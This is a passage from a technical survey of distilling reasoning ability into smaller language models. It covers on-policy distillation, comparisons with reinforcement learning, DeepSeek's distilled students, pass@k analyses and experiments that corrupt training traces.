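which is the reverse divergence. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the difference is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, and the update makes the token less likely. If the student gave 0.4 and the teacher gives 0.8, the difference is −0.69 and the token becomes more likely. The student then makes new attempts with its updated parameters.

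Most implementations adjust each token using only the difference at that token and ignore its effect on later tokens. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, show that this shortcut gives a biased estimate of the true gradient but with much lower variance. The worst-case bound on the variance grows with the square of the response length, compared with the fourth power when effects on later tokens are included.

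The approach comes from imitation learning, where robotics researchers let a learner act, ask an expert what it should have done, and retrain it on the answers. Two papers applied it to language models in June 2023. In one, Agarwal and colleagues used their method, GKD, to train T5 students of 77 million to 800 million parameters with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. On arithmetic reasoning, training on the students' own text gave 1.9 times the improvement of earlier distillation methods. They used the forward divergence there, so the choice of whose text to train on is separate from the choice of divergence.

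Gu and colleagues used the reverse divergence to train students on text the students had generated. Some students repeated phrases because the teacher scored repetition highly. To counter this, the researchers drew each token from a mixture of the student's and teacher's probabilities, with a 20% weight on the teacher's. The total score also favoured short responses, so students learned to return empty ones. The researchers countered this by averaging the score over length.

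Alibaba's Qwen team made the method part of a production recipe in 2025. Its "strong-to-weak" training for small models starts with SFT on responses from larger Qwen3 models and continues with on-policy distillation. To measure the effect of the second stage, the team took an 8-billion-parameter student that had finished the first and continued its training in two ways, both using only mathematics and code.

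| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| + reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| + on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on every benchmark with a tenth of the compute, although the comparison excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The Qwen team also concludes that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 exam and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 one, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. Each exam has 30 problems, so this conclusion rests on one extra problem per exam.

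*On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025 by the American AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reported a partial replication and gave more detail on how much training was needed. SFT on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3 first brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on the 2024 AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, covering some 77,000 prompts, then raised the score to 70%. Extrapolating from the SFT curve, the company estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%.

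On that estimate, on-policy distillation needed 9 times less computation than further SFT if the teacher's solutions already existed, and about 30 times less if the developer had to generate them. These ratios seem to cover only the improvement from 60% to 70%, because the computation listed for further SFT is four times that for the first 400,000 prompts, which fits 1.6 million additional prompts. When the initial SFT is included, the ratios fall to roughly 3.4 and 4.4. The saving is still large, but it depends on an extrapolated SFT score.

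In a second experiment, Thinking Machines Lab compared the method with reinforcement learning. It trained the base model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps, using 50 to 100 times less computation. The teacher scores every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one score per attempt. The copy also didn't have to discover a good strategy by trial and error.

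In the post's example of these token scores, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low probability to the tokens that began the misguided steps, but not to the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

### When on-policy distillation fails

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that these successes depend heavily on the pairing of teacher and student. Li, Zuo and colleagues tried two teachers for the 1.5-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to the first teacher, a copy of itself with further reinforcement learning. It did not improve at all with the second, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, although that model scored slightly higher than the first teacher.

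Li, Zuo and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, with the improved 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student and the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher. The student fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning, even though the teacher had the higher benchmark score. They conclude that the teacher and student need similar ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must also have learned something that the student's training did not include.

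*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. The distillation loss fell by 96.2% in 200 updates with teachers made by training the student further with reinforcement learning, but by only 25.1% with larger teachers. The large savings over reinforcement learning that Thinking Machines Lab found therefore come from the most favourable kind of teacher-student pair.

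A good teacher passes on more than correct answers, but it is less clear what. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) found that a teacher with extra reinforcement learning helped even on problems it could not solve, while a teacher trained by the student's own recipe did not help even on problems it always solved. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes that a teacher helps when its token scores separate the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Li, Zuo and colleagues averaged the scores over each attempt, the teacher that didn't help ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one 75% of the time, slightly more often than the teacher that did help (73%).

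On-policy training spares the student from unfamiliar text, but the teacher then has to judge beginnings that it would never have written, which is a further problem when responses are long. Li, Zuo and colleagues cut off long student attempts at various points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 the advantage was only 2 points. Training worked best with responses limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 and above. This limit is a drawback because exposure bias, which on-policy training is meant to reduce, should matter most for long traces.

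Repetition is also still a problem, because a method that scores tokens one at a time can fail to discourage loops. Once a student has started a loop, the next repetition is easy to predict, and Fu, Huang and colleagues show a teacher assigning high probability to each repeated token. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse divergence "unhackable", arguing that a low value always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. That is roughly true for whole responses, since a teacher rarely falls into a loop.

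In their main experiment, the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the teacher was OpenThinker3-7B, the same model after SFT on the OpenThoughts3 data. SFT had raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks from 28.2% to 56.0%. Ordinary on-policy distillation from that teacher reached 36.4%, and the best variant reached 41.7%. The distillation runs used far fewer problems, so the comparison isn't even, but it shows that on-policy distillation does not automatically recover the gains from SFT.

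### Whether the student needs SFT first

Both 2023 methods, the Qwen3 comparison and the first of Thinking Machines Lab's two experiments started from students that had already had SFT. SFT comes first because a student can only learn from tokens it samples. If a base model almost never writes "Wait, let me check", the teacher has almost no samples of that phrase to score highly. SFT can make such tokens likely enough to appear, and on-policy distillation can then adjust how often the student uses them.

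Li, Zuo and colleagues tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter base model and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. A student trained on 200,000 of the teacher's responses before on-policy distillation performed much better in the end than one that began distillation at once. The first student received much more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order of the stages. However, its token predictions matched the teacher's more closely from the start of distillation, and its training was steadier.

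Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, report the opposite for students that already follow instructions. In the two pairs they tested, a round of SFT on the teacher's solutions lowered the final score. The results are compatible if SFT mainly gets a student to write usable solutions, which an instruction-tuned model can already do.

The student's text may not need to be freshly sampled during training. In the same work, Zhao, Fu and colleagues sampled attempts once, from the untrained student, and reused them throughout. This beat ordinary on-policy distillation in 14 of 17 pairs. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, it raised the student's average on four sets of contest problems from 18.3% to 57.4%. The ordinary method reached 44.9%, and the teacher scored 62.1%.

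The advantage was largest for pairs in which teacher and student initially favoured different tokens. In those pairs, repeated sampling produced longer and stranger attempts, on which the teacher's scores were less useful. Replacing the student's attempts with the teacher's own solutions gave worse results, so it matters that the student wrote the text, even if it did so before training began.

### What a developer can do with text alone

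SFT needs only the teacher's text, whereas on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for tokens that the student chose. For on-policy distillation, the developer must therefore either run the teacher or use a service that scores user-supplied text. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that scoring only the sampled token, which takes one number per position, worked about as well as comparing the 4 to 64 most likely tokens at each position.

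The two models should also split text into tokens the same way. In the experiment by Fu, Huang and colleagues, the student and teacher could split the marker that opens the thinking part differently, so the teacher gave a correct marker a low score. Leaving such special tokens out of the loss raised the student's average from 36.4% to 40.7%. These requirements rule out many proprietary teachers and make it harder to use open ones from another model family.

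Developers who have only text can still change how much each token counts. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT gradient as if the student were learning by reinforcement from its own samples. In that form, the reward for reproducing the teacher's text is proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the student's probability for it, so the least likely text gets the largest reward. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the student's current probability for that token:

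$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t,$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ means that the gradient treats the factor as a constant. The push on the correct token's score changes from $1 - p_t$ to $p_t(1 - p_t)$. For a token at 0.5 the push is halved, while for one at 0.01 it becomes a hundred times smaller. This weakens the pressure to cover everything the teacher does. After training on 100,000 mathematics solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.6% on five benchmarks, compared with 18.0% after ordinary SFT and 15.9% before training.

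Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, found a similar gain on the same model (32.8% against 17.0%), but not on every task. On medical questions the two losses performed about equally. On puzzles made of letters drawn with text characters, which hardly appeared in the models' pretraining data, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.2% after ordinary SFT and zero after training with the reweighted loss. In mathematics, the advantage of reweighting grew with model size, from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

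Reweighting therefore suits a student that already knows most of what the solutions contain. It may work poorly when a base model is first trained on long traces, because the model likely assigns low probability to the phrases that begin a check or a correction. Wu and colleagues limited their training inputs to 2,048 tokens, which is too short to test this on the traces that reasoning models now produce.

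## How much students gain in mathematics and code

SFT on long traces can produce large gains in mathematics without on-policy training or reweighted losses. The best-known evidence comes from six student models that DeepSeek released with R1 in January 2025.

### DeepSeek's six students

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, all six students trained on the same 804,745 examples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, about 20,000 in science and logic, and 177,812 on general tasks such as creative writing. The mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens and the code examples about 7,400. DeepSeek sampled the reasoning traces from an intermediate version of R1, kept only the correct ones, and dropped any that were hard to read, for example because they mixed languages. Each student went through the data two or three times, and none was trained with reinforcement learning (RL).

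The students started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 or Meta's Llama 3 models. The Codeforces column gives the estimated rating of a human contestant with the same results.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
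| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| Intermediate R1 (teacher) | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 1687 |

The 32-billion-parameter student almost matches its teacher on AIME and Codeforces, and trails it by 6 to 9 points on LiveCodeBench and GPQA. Among the Qwen students, most of the improvement with size comes between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, where the AIME score rises by 26.6 points. It rises by only 2.9 points between 14 and 32 billion, which is less than one of the exam's 30 problems. The two smallest Qwen students started from versions specialised in mathematics and the larger ones from general versions, so size alone doesn't explain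 the trend.

The smallest student's gains are uneven. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, measured its base model at about 61% on MATH500, so distillation added about 23 points there. On LiveCodeBench it scored 16.9%, so it gained at most 16.9 points. Its GPQA score is only 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It beats GPT-4o on both mathematics benchmarks but gets half of GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench, although its Codeforces rating is higher. The base model's specialisation probably explains part of this, and so does the data, which has almost 40 mathematics examples for every science one. Very small students also have trouble learning from long traces.

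A small distillation run produces much smaller gains. In *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models*, Baral, Khanal and colleagues (2026) trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B on R1's solutions, and it began to overfit after only 200 training iterations. Five runs of that length raised its average on problems from a mathematics competition from 64.7% to 69.4%. R1 scored 91.4%, so the student closed less than a fifth of the gap.

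All these scores depend on how the evaluators ran the test, so a difference of a few points between two papers is weak evidence that one model is better than another. DeepSeek's 72.6% for the 32-billion-parameter student on the 2024 AIME is an average over 64 attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.6. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, got 64.2% for the same model with eight attempts at a temperature of 1, and also cite 76.7% from another source. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* treats a score as a property of the whole set-up, which includes the prompt, the sampling settings and the token limit as well as the model.

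### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by RL alone to test whether a student could do as well without a teacher. Training ran for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, on mathematics, code and science problems. This model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled student. The distilled student also led on LiveCodeBench (57.2% against 40.2%), GPQA Diamond (62.1% against 55.0%) and MATH500 (94.3% against 91.6%).

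This is strong evidence for distillation when a developer can already get a good teacher's solutions. It doesn't show that distillation is the cheaper way to create reasoning ability from scratch, because the comparison leaves out the cost of the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* puts that cost at 147,000 GPU hours, or about $294,000, on top of pretraining a base model with 671 billion parameters. The paper concludes that distillation is economical, but that going further may still need stronger base models and more RL.

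The experiment also tested only one RL recipe. In an evaluation by Sun and colleagues, QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with large-scale RL, scored 75.0%, while DeepSeek's distilled student scored 64.2%. This isn't a controlled comparison either, because Alibaba has not published how much data it used, but RL at this size can clearly exceed 47%.

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that distilling on a small number of teacher examples outperformed RL from the same base model. The paper attributes this to the distilled model's more flexible reasoning, which includes trying several approaches and keeping track of its own progress.

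### Small reasoning models in 2026

Developers of the strongest small models now use both methods, starting with distillation. The table compares two models from 2026 with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. The AIME scores come from different years' exams and the LiveCodeBench scores from different sets of problems, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Model | Starting model | Training stages | AIME (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
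|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 7B student (January 2025) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on teacher traces | 55.5 (2024) | 37.6 |
| VibeThinker-3B (June 2026) | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | SFT on teacher traces, RL, SFT on its own solutions, RL on instructions | 94.3 (2026) | 80.2 |
| TwIL-8B (November 2026) | Granite 4.2 8B | SFT on reasoning traces, RL, RL that rewards short traces | 88.3 (2025) | 81.6 |

The figures for TwIL-8B, from the company webAI, come from Le Fil IA's *webAI lance TwIL-8B, un modèle de raisonnement de 8,8 milliards de paramètres* (2026). Those for VibeThinker-3B come from *VibeThinker-3B* (2026), by Xu, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Sina Weibo. VibeThinker-3B's AIME score is about the same as that of DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. The smaller model also had a 96.1% acceptance rate in LeetCode programming contests held in the seven weeks before the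 report came out, so it probably had not memorised the answers.

It is hard to tell how much of VibeThinker's score comes from its teachers. Xu and colleagues trained it for five epochs on several teacher solutions per problem, then for two more on hard problems with traces of at least 5,000 tokens. Before each phase of RL, they removed the problems that the model always or never solved. What the model had learned from its teachers therefore determined which problems RL could use, so the contributions of the teachers and RL can't simply be added together.

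The gains from distillation and RL can be compared more directly, though more roughly, in DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, because other groups have continued its training with RL. Distillation had raised its MATH500 score by more than 20 points. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (Dang and Ngo, 2025) compiles scores in which the RL-trained successor, DeepScaleR, gains another 5 points on MATH500 (82.8% to 87.8%) and 14 on the 2024 AIME (28.8% to 43.1%). RL thus added less than distillation on MATH500, where little room for improvement was left, but it added a good deal on the harder AIME.

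Dang and Ngo's own RL runs, the cheapest of which cost about $42, are less informative. One run solved 14 of the 30 AIME problems (46.7%) and the other two solved 9 each (30.0%), but with so few problems, much of the difference could be chance. On MATH500 the three runs gained between 1 and 3 points, and performance fell when training continued longer.

The proportions are similar in larger projects. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active per token. The model was trained on 1.2 million traces from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then with RL on 2,847 problems.

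These models have improved less in knowledge than in reasoning. Xu and colleagues report that VibeThinker-3B still trails larger models on GPQA Diamond, and they propose that models need few parameters for reasoning that can be checked but many for broad factual knowledge. The weak GPQA score of DeepSeek's smallest student is consistent with this idea, but it could also result from developers training small models on far more mathematics than science.

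### New ability or greater reliability

A student's pass@1 score can rise because it solves problems it couldn't solve before, or because it more consistently solves problems it used to get right only occasionally. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct attempt is $1 - (1 - p)^k$.

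Kim and colleagues use three problems to show how the two measures can rank two models differently. Model A solves two of the problems 90% of the time and the third 0.3% of the time, while model B solves each of them half the time. At pass@1, A leads by 60% to 50%. With 256 attempts, A has a 54% chance of solving the third problem at least once, so it averages 85% and B averages almost 100%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern after RL in several model families. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but their base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at $k = 128$. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct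 answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

With distillation, by contrast, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student stayed well above its base model across the whole range of $k$, and Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can give a student reasoning patterns it did not have. Their evidence comes from one student, but Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern in the 1.5-billion-parameter student. On the 2025 AIME, an exam held after the base model's release, the smaller student solved 70.0% of problems at least once in 256 attempts and its base model solved 56.7%, a difference of four problems. Another 256 attempts did not raise the base model's score.

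To find out what the student had learned, Kim and colleagues then trained the same base model on solutions from an early version of QwQ-32B, but only to problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. They reasoned that these solutions could teach a style of reasoning but no new mathematics. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the advantage over the base model disappeared at large $k$, the number of attempts allowed per problem, much as it does after RL. They conclude that distillation extends the range of problems a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge.

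The experiment supports a narrower claim because its student was trained on fewer than 30,000 solutions, all to MATH problems, whereas DeepSeek's was trained on about 800,000 examples from a different teacher, covering a much wider range of problems. Any of these differences could account for the result. A teacher's solution to a problem the student can already solve may also use a theorem or method that is new to the student, so the filter doesn't reliably exclude new knowledge.

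Later work has mostly challenged the claim about RL rather than the one about distillation. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that RL made some solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The average hid this gain because other problems became unsolvable during training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can build new abilities by combining steps the model can already do separately. By contrast, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) maintains that ordinary RL only reweights solutions the model already produces, while distillation changes which solutions are available to it. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a consensus that RL may produce new behaviour near the edge of a model's competence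 and otherwise makes the model more consistent.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Kim and colleagues calculate that a model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, so an ability that seems new at pass@256 may previously have been very rare. For someone who runs the student once per problem, a rise from 0.1% to 60% is equally useful whether or not the ability counts as new.

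On the easier benchmarks, the whole gain could come from students more reliably solving problems that the base model could already solve sometimes. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model solves 97.2% of MATH500 problems at least once in 256 attempts, while the distilled student solves 83.9% in a single attempt. On AIME, students also seem to gain some problems that the base model could almost never solve.

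### Which problems improve

Sun and colleagues sorted the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME into four tiers by how well existing models did on them: 4 easy, 10 medium, 12 hard and 4 extremely hard. They then trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on different numbers of R1's traces. The table also includes OpenThinker2, a publicly available student model trained from the same model on about a million traces.

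| Training | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) | Extremely hard (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| 100 traces | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| 500 traces | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 traces | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| 5,000 traces | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 62.9 |
| 20,000 traces | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 63.8 |
| OpenThinker2 (about 1 million) | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
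| R1 itself | 100.0 | 98.8 | 78.1 | 9.4 | 78.8 |

Training on 100 traces made the student worse, but 1,000 were enough for it to solve most medium problems. Scores on those problems were much the same whether the traces covered only algebra, only geometry or only number theory. The improvement from 100 to 1,000 traces is partly a result of how Sun and colleagues defined medium problems, as those that students trained on about 1,000 examples mostly solve. Accuracy on the hard problems is more informative. It rises more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of traces, and levels off near 65%.

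The hard problems have many steps, and errors compound across them as they do across the tokens of a long trace. Sun and colleagues split one geometry problem into four parts and gave them to s1.1, a student trained on 1,000 of R1's traces. It solved the parts in 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of attempts. The product of these rates is 33%, close to its 37.5% success rate on the full problem.

On this exam, a 32-billion-parameter student trained with a small amount of distillation fell short of its teacher, R1, mainly in reliability. After training on 1,000 geometry traces, the student solved 90% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. R1 reached 90% in eight attempts, and its average score was 20 points higher.

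Training on more traces did not help students solve the extremely hard problems, on which R1 mostly fails. In one, the task is to find the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. Counting cases by the number of blue corners works well, but R1 repeatedly tries to apply inclusion–exclusion, a formula for counting overlapping sets, to the rotations. A student trained on R1's solutions is therefore unlikely to encounter a better approach.

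Kim and colleagues did a similar analysis of 1.5-billion-parameter students, grouping the MATH500 problems by how often the base model solved them. DeepSeek's student improved in every group, including the problems the base model had never solved. Of the 18 problems the base model solved in 1 to 4 of its 256 attempts, DeepSeek's student could no longer solve 2. The student that Kim and colleagues trained only on solvable problems could no longer solve 7, so narrow distillation can improve the average while making the student worse on the hardest problems.

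### The contribution of mathematical pretraining

Most of these results come from Qwen models, and two of DeepSeek's students started from versions with extra mathematical pretraining. Sun and colleagues chose Qwen partly because its models, unlike Llama models, show behaviours such as checking and backtracking before any training on traces.

DeepSeek's Llama student is slightly larger than its 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and had the same training data, but it scored 5 points lower on the 2024 AIME and 4 points lower on MATH500. The two were level on GPQA, and the Llama student scored 2 points higher on LiveCodeBench. A deficit only in mathematics is consistent with mathematical pretraining being the cause, though the two model families differ in many other ways. The deficit is also small compared with the gains from distillation, at least with 800,000 examples.

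RL without a teacher seems to depend more on the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early RL runs on 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, because the models began repeating themselves as their responses grew longer. But RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model, reached 22.3% on the 2024 exam, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose that model because it came out before the first public reasoning model, so its pretraining data could not have included long traces from one.

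## Which features of a solution the student learns from

A teacher's solution contains a final answer, a sequence of steps and often passages of exploration and checking, and it has a particular style and length. The student trains on all of these features at once, so its score doesn't show which of them helped. To find out, researchers change one feature of the training solutions, retrain the student and compare the results.

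### Correct answers and correct steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, started with 4,618 correct long traces on mathematics problems, written by an early version of QwQ-32B. They made five altered versions of this set and collected an equal number of traces that ended in wrong answers, then trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each set. The model averaged 56.7% on four sets of competition problems before training and 66.3% after training on the unaltered traces.

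| Change to the training traces | Share changed | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with wrong answers | 100% | 63.1 |
| Digits replaced at random | 20% / 50% / 70% / 100% | 64.5 / 64.2 / 62.0 / 2.7 |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 20% / 50% / 100% | 62.3 / 65.9 / 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 33% / 67% / 100% | 62.3 / 57.2 / 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 33% / 67% / 100% | 62.3 / 53.5 / 49.5 |
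| Steps replaced with steps from other traces | 33% / 67% / 100% | 63.7 / 52.0 / 44.5 |

Traces with wrong answers were almost as useful as traces with correct ones. Most of the 3.2-point difference comes from AIME, where the student solved 9 of the 30 problems after training on wrong answers and 12 after training on correct ones. The published version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), mentions only one training run. Removing 20% of phrases such as "wait" also gave a lower score than removing all of them, so a difference of three points could easily be noise.

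The results for random digits look odd. Replacing 70% of the digits cost only 4.3 points, but replacing all of them brought the score down to 2.7%. A short calculation suggests why. If the researchers replace a share $c$ of the digits, the original digit still appears with probability

$$(1 - c) + \frac{c}{10},$$

because a random digit matches it one time in ten. At $c = 0.7$ this is 0.37, against 0.07 for each of the other digits, so a student that fits the data well still favours the original. At $c = 1$ all ten digits are equally likely, and the student learns to write numbers at random. The calculation is generous, since the student also sees wrong digits earlier in the trace. But this student could already do arithmetic (it solved 84.8% of MATH500 before training), and random digits give it no consistent error to learn.

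A weaker student has more to learn from the steps themselves. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 solutions per problem from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They made one training set from solutions with correct answers and another from those with wrong answers. The table gives the best scores of a 2-billion-parameter student, Gemma-2-2B. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises, and Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

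| Task | Trained on correct answers (%) | Trained on wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 38 | 40 |
| MATH500 | 23 | 19 |
| MBPP | 29 | 26 |
| Countdown | 36 | 16 |

Before training, the student solved 12% of MATH500, or 17% with four worked examples in its prompt. Even training on wrong solutions therefore helped, though part of the gain may come from learning how to set out an answer. On GSM8K, the teacher produced wrong solutions to only 594 of the problems, and the correct set was a random sample of the same size. The wrong set therefore probably contained harder problems, which makes the GSM8K result less surprising. Ahmad and colleagues' comparison of passing and failing programs had the same bias.

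If a solution has twenty steps and only one contains a slip, the other nineteen are good examples for the student, but a check of the final answer rejects the whole solution if that answer is wrong. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer solutions from each of two models and judged that 6 from the first and 7 from the second had only minor problems. Among ten correct-answer solutions from each model, they judged 4 from the first and 2 from the second to be fundamentally flawed.

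One of the flawed solutions answers a problem in which a student must choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses, algebra and geometry. The teacher correctly counted 3 programmes with both mathematics courses. It then counted the same 3 programmes twice more, as "algebra and another mathematics course" and as "geometry and another mathematics course". The total of 9 is right only because the teacher also missed 6 programmes, 3 with algebra but not geometry and 3 with geometry but not algebra.

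This tolerance does not extend to Countdown, where one wrong operation usually misses the target. Chandra and colleagues found that all three of their students scored roughly twice as high there after training on correct solutions as on wrong ones. They also had the 27-billion-parameter model write deliberately bad solutions to MATH problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct ones. Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH500 fell from 23% with none to 18% when bad solutions made up a quarter of the data, 14% at half, 12% at three-quarters and 8% when every solution was bad; this last score was lower than with no training.

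Chandra and colleagues argue that model-written solutions work well because they resemble text the student would write itself. But judging by the student's initial loss, the bad solutions resembled its own text about as closely as the correct ones did (0.59 against 0.57) and still did harm, so a familiar style doesn't make up for wrong steps. Chandra and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models tolerated many isolated slips but very few errors that spoiled every later step. That distinction fits both the random digits, which the student mostly ignored, and the invented formulas.

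### The order of the steps

Li, Cao and colleagues used a language model to split the thinking part of each trace into steps at every check, backtrack or change of direction. They then shuffled, deleted or replaced steps but left the tidy final solution unchanged. When they deleted all the thinking, the student trained only on the final solutions and scored 49.5%, lower than before training.

Deleting steps also shortens the traces, so the researchers tried replacing steps with ones from other correct traces, which keeps the length about the same. Replacing every step gave even worse results. Each new step made sense in its original trace, but a step about counting might now appear in the middle of a geometry solution.

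Shuffling is a cleaner test of order because every step still belongs to the right problem. With two-thirds of the steps shuffled, training raised the score only from 56.7% to 57.2%. Students trained on shuffled traces wrote long responses full of words such as "wait", but more than 92% of their responses opened with such a word, before there was anything to reconsider. They also referred to calculations they had never made. Presumably this happens because the text before a shuffled step does little to help predict it, so the student learns to write steps that don't build on its earlier work.

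The original paper's subtitle, which claims that structure matters and content doesn't, overstates the results. Altering a third of the steps lowered scores by 2.6 to 4.0 points, about as much as wrong answers did. Randomising every digit lowered them more than any change to the steps. The published version drops the subtitle and limits the claim to fine-tuning on small amounts of data.

### Exploration and checking

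A trace whose steps are in the right order can still digress. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compared traces from an updated version of R1 with traces from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Both teachers solved the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only traces with correct answers. They trained four base models on each teacher's traces and averaged the scores on five sets of competition problems.

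| Student | R1 traces (%) | gpt-oss traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |

The students trained on R1's traces did worse even though their training loss was much lower, at 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6. The difference persisted when Li, Xi and colleagues trained for longer or raised the response limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens. "Generalization" in the paper's title means performance on new mathematics problems, so these results don't cover other subjects.

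The average loss is lower on R1's traces than on gpt-oss's because R1's contain more routine text. After training, about three-quarters of the tokens in R1's traces had a loss below 0.1, including many in simple calculations. The average losses were similar (1.53 for R1 and 1.78 for gpt-oss) on words that mark a turn in the argument, such as "perhaps" in R1's traces and "thus" in gpt-oss's. The overall loss is therefore a poor measure of how well a student has learned to decide what to do next.

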